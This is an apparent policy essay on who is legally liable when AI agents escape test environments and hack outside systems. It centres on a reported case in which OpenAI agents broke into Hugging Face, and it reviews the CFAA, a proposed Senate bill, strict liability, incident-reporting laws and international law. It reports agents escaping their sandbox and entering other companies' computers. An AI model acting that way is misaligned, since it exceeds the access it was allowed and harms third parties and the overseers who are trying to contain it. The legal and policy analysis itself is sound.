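Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that anyone could take the published reports on the incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The replacement makes the harm vivid, but it also supplies intent, the missing legal element. American law holds a company responsible for what its employees intend when they act for it at work, but it has no settled rule of that kind for software.

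Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at the AI companies told an agent to enter another company's systems. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, expects it to be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company, even if an agent can intend something (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

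Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, replies that only the company behind the first incident could plausibly say it didn't know what its agents might do. After several incidents, he regards another as at least a knowing risk. This is persuasive as an argument that a company was careless, especially one like OpenAI that had received earlier alerts about the same set of tests. It is less persuasive under the CFAA, because a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular run will enter a particular computer. One part of the CFAA punishes reckless damage, but only when the access was intentional.

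Supporters of prosecution also cite Robert Morris, who was convicted under the CFAA after his 1988 program spread out of control across the early internet. Techdirt raises the comparison but doubts that it fits, since no person decided to break into Hugging Face and the damage was much smaller. The cases also differ because Morris deliberately released a program he had written to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't intend the damage, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a test environment.

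Government officials have so far leaned towards caution. According to Tucker, FBI Director Kash Patel wants to pursue people who create models to commit crimes, and would not punish someone who built a model lawfully before a criminal altered it. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against reckless testing and would have to decide whether to make an example of a company. Techdirt quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the department would be keener to charge a Chinese company for the same conduct.

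Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), says an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

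The developer's test would be much easier to meet than the present one, because nearly every leading model can now hack to some degree. Most cases would then depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. "Should have known" is a familiar standard for compensation, but a harsh one for a prison sentence. Bailey questions whether an amendment for one kind of software would help, since laws like the CFAA are meant to be neutral about technology. Time is also short, because the bill lapses unless it passes before the new Congress meets in early January 2027.

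In his main argument, Hawley treats agents as products. He argues in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) that whoever recklessly makes a product that shuts down a hospital or bank should be responsible. Other Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. The White House preferred safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", but a victim can't enforce a moral commitment in court.

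Ohm sees more promise in civil law. Courts have applied negligence rules to new technologies for centuries, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices. Neither always requires proof of intent to cause harm. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would also let consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA, and would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when an agent's attack causes death or serious injury.

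Strict liability would spare victims much of the argument over which error was decisive, and it would fall on companies that can insure themselves and change their products. But a developer would also pay for risks it can't control, such as an operator giving an agent far too much access. Ohm's limit to death and serious injury reduces this problem but leaves out nearly everything agents have done so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face. For financial losses, a duty of reasonable care for both developers and operators seems fairer. A party that kept no log could then have to prove that it took reasonable care.

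Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. A victim may also choose not to use existing law. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, so a court may never get to settle these questions in the best-documented case.

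### Reporting incidents across borders

A shared reporting system could help victims and operators find each other sooner than Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July, but current laws require few reports. *Media Monitor* describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover only critical incidents, such as those involving more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases a catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the July break-in.

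A bill in the US House of Representatives would go further. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and telemetry (automatic records of its operation). The duty to preserve records may be more useful for tracing than the duty to report, because a report is of limited use if the company later deletes the logs. At the Senate hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for companies to disclose incident logs to third parties, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted them to preserve agents' written reasoning.

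None of this would automatically reach the distributor in Osaka. A report to an American department helps a foreign victim only if the department passes it on, and the department may hesitate if the report describes an unrepaired flaw or embarrasses an American company. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common format for AI incident reports, which lets governments count and compare incidents. To match an operator's records with a victim's, governments also need exact times, internet addresses and hashes of stolen credentials. National computer emergency teams already exchange such details after ordinary cyberattacks, so extending their work to agents would probably be quicker than setting up a new international body.

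International law also gives states some responsibility, but victims can make little use of it. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Partnership on AI article in Just Security, argues that existing law applies to agents without a special treaty. States may not use agents to interfere coercively in other countries, and they arguably have a duty to take care that agents developed or run on their territory don't harm people elsewhere. The article concedes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that no central body enforces these rules.

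It may be getting harder for a state to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. Kajunju's argument about companies also applies to governments, since a state whose laboratories have reported several escapes can hardly call the next one a surprise. But only another state could bring a claim against it on these grounds, and Vietnam is unlikely to start a dispute with Ireland over one late delivery of connectors.

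The article recommends testing, human oversight of high-stakes decisions, and effective remedies for those affected. It also recommends that the UN appoint an expert on AI and human rights and use its new scientific panel and policy forum. These measures could help governments agree on what care requires, though slowly, and companies' human rights commitments would remain voluntary. States might more easily reach a narrower agreement on records, which could set a minimum retention period for logs of agents' external actions and require each large provider to answer preservation requests within a day. Six months would be an obvious starting point for retention because EU and Chinese law already use it for some logs, although an average request for mutual legal assistance would still take longer than that.
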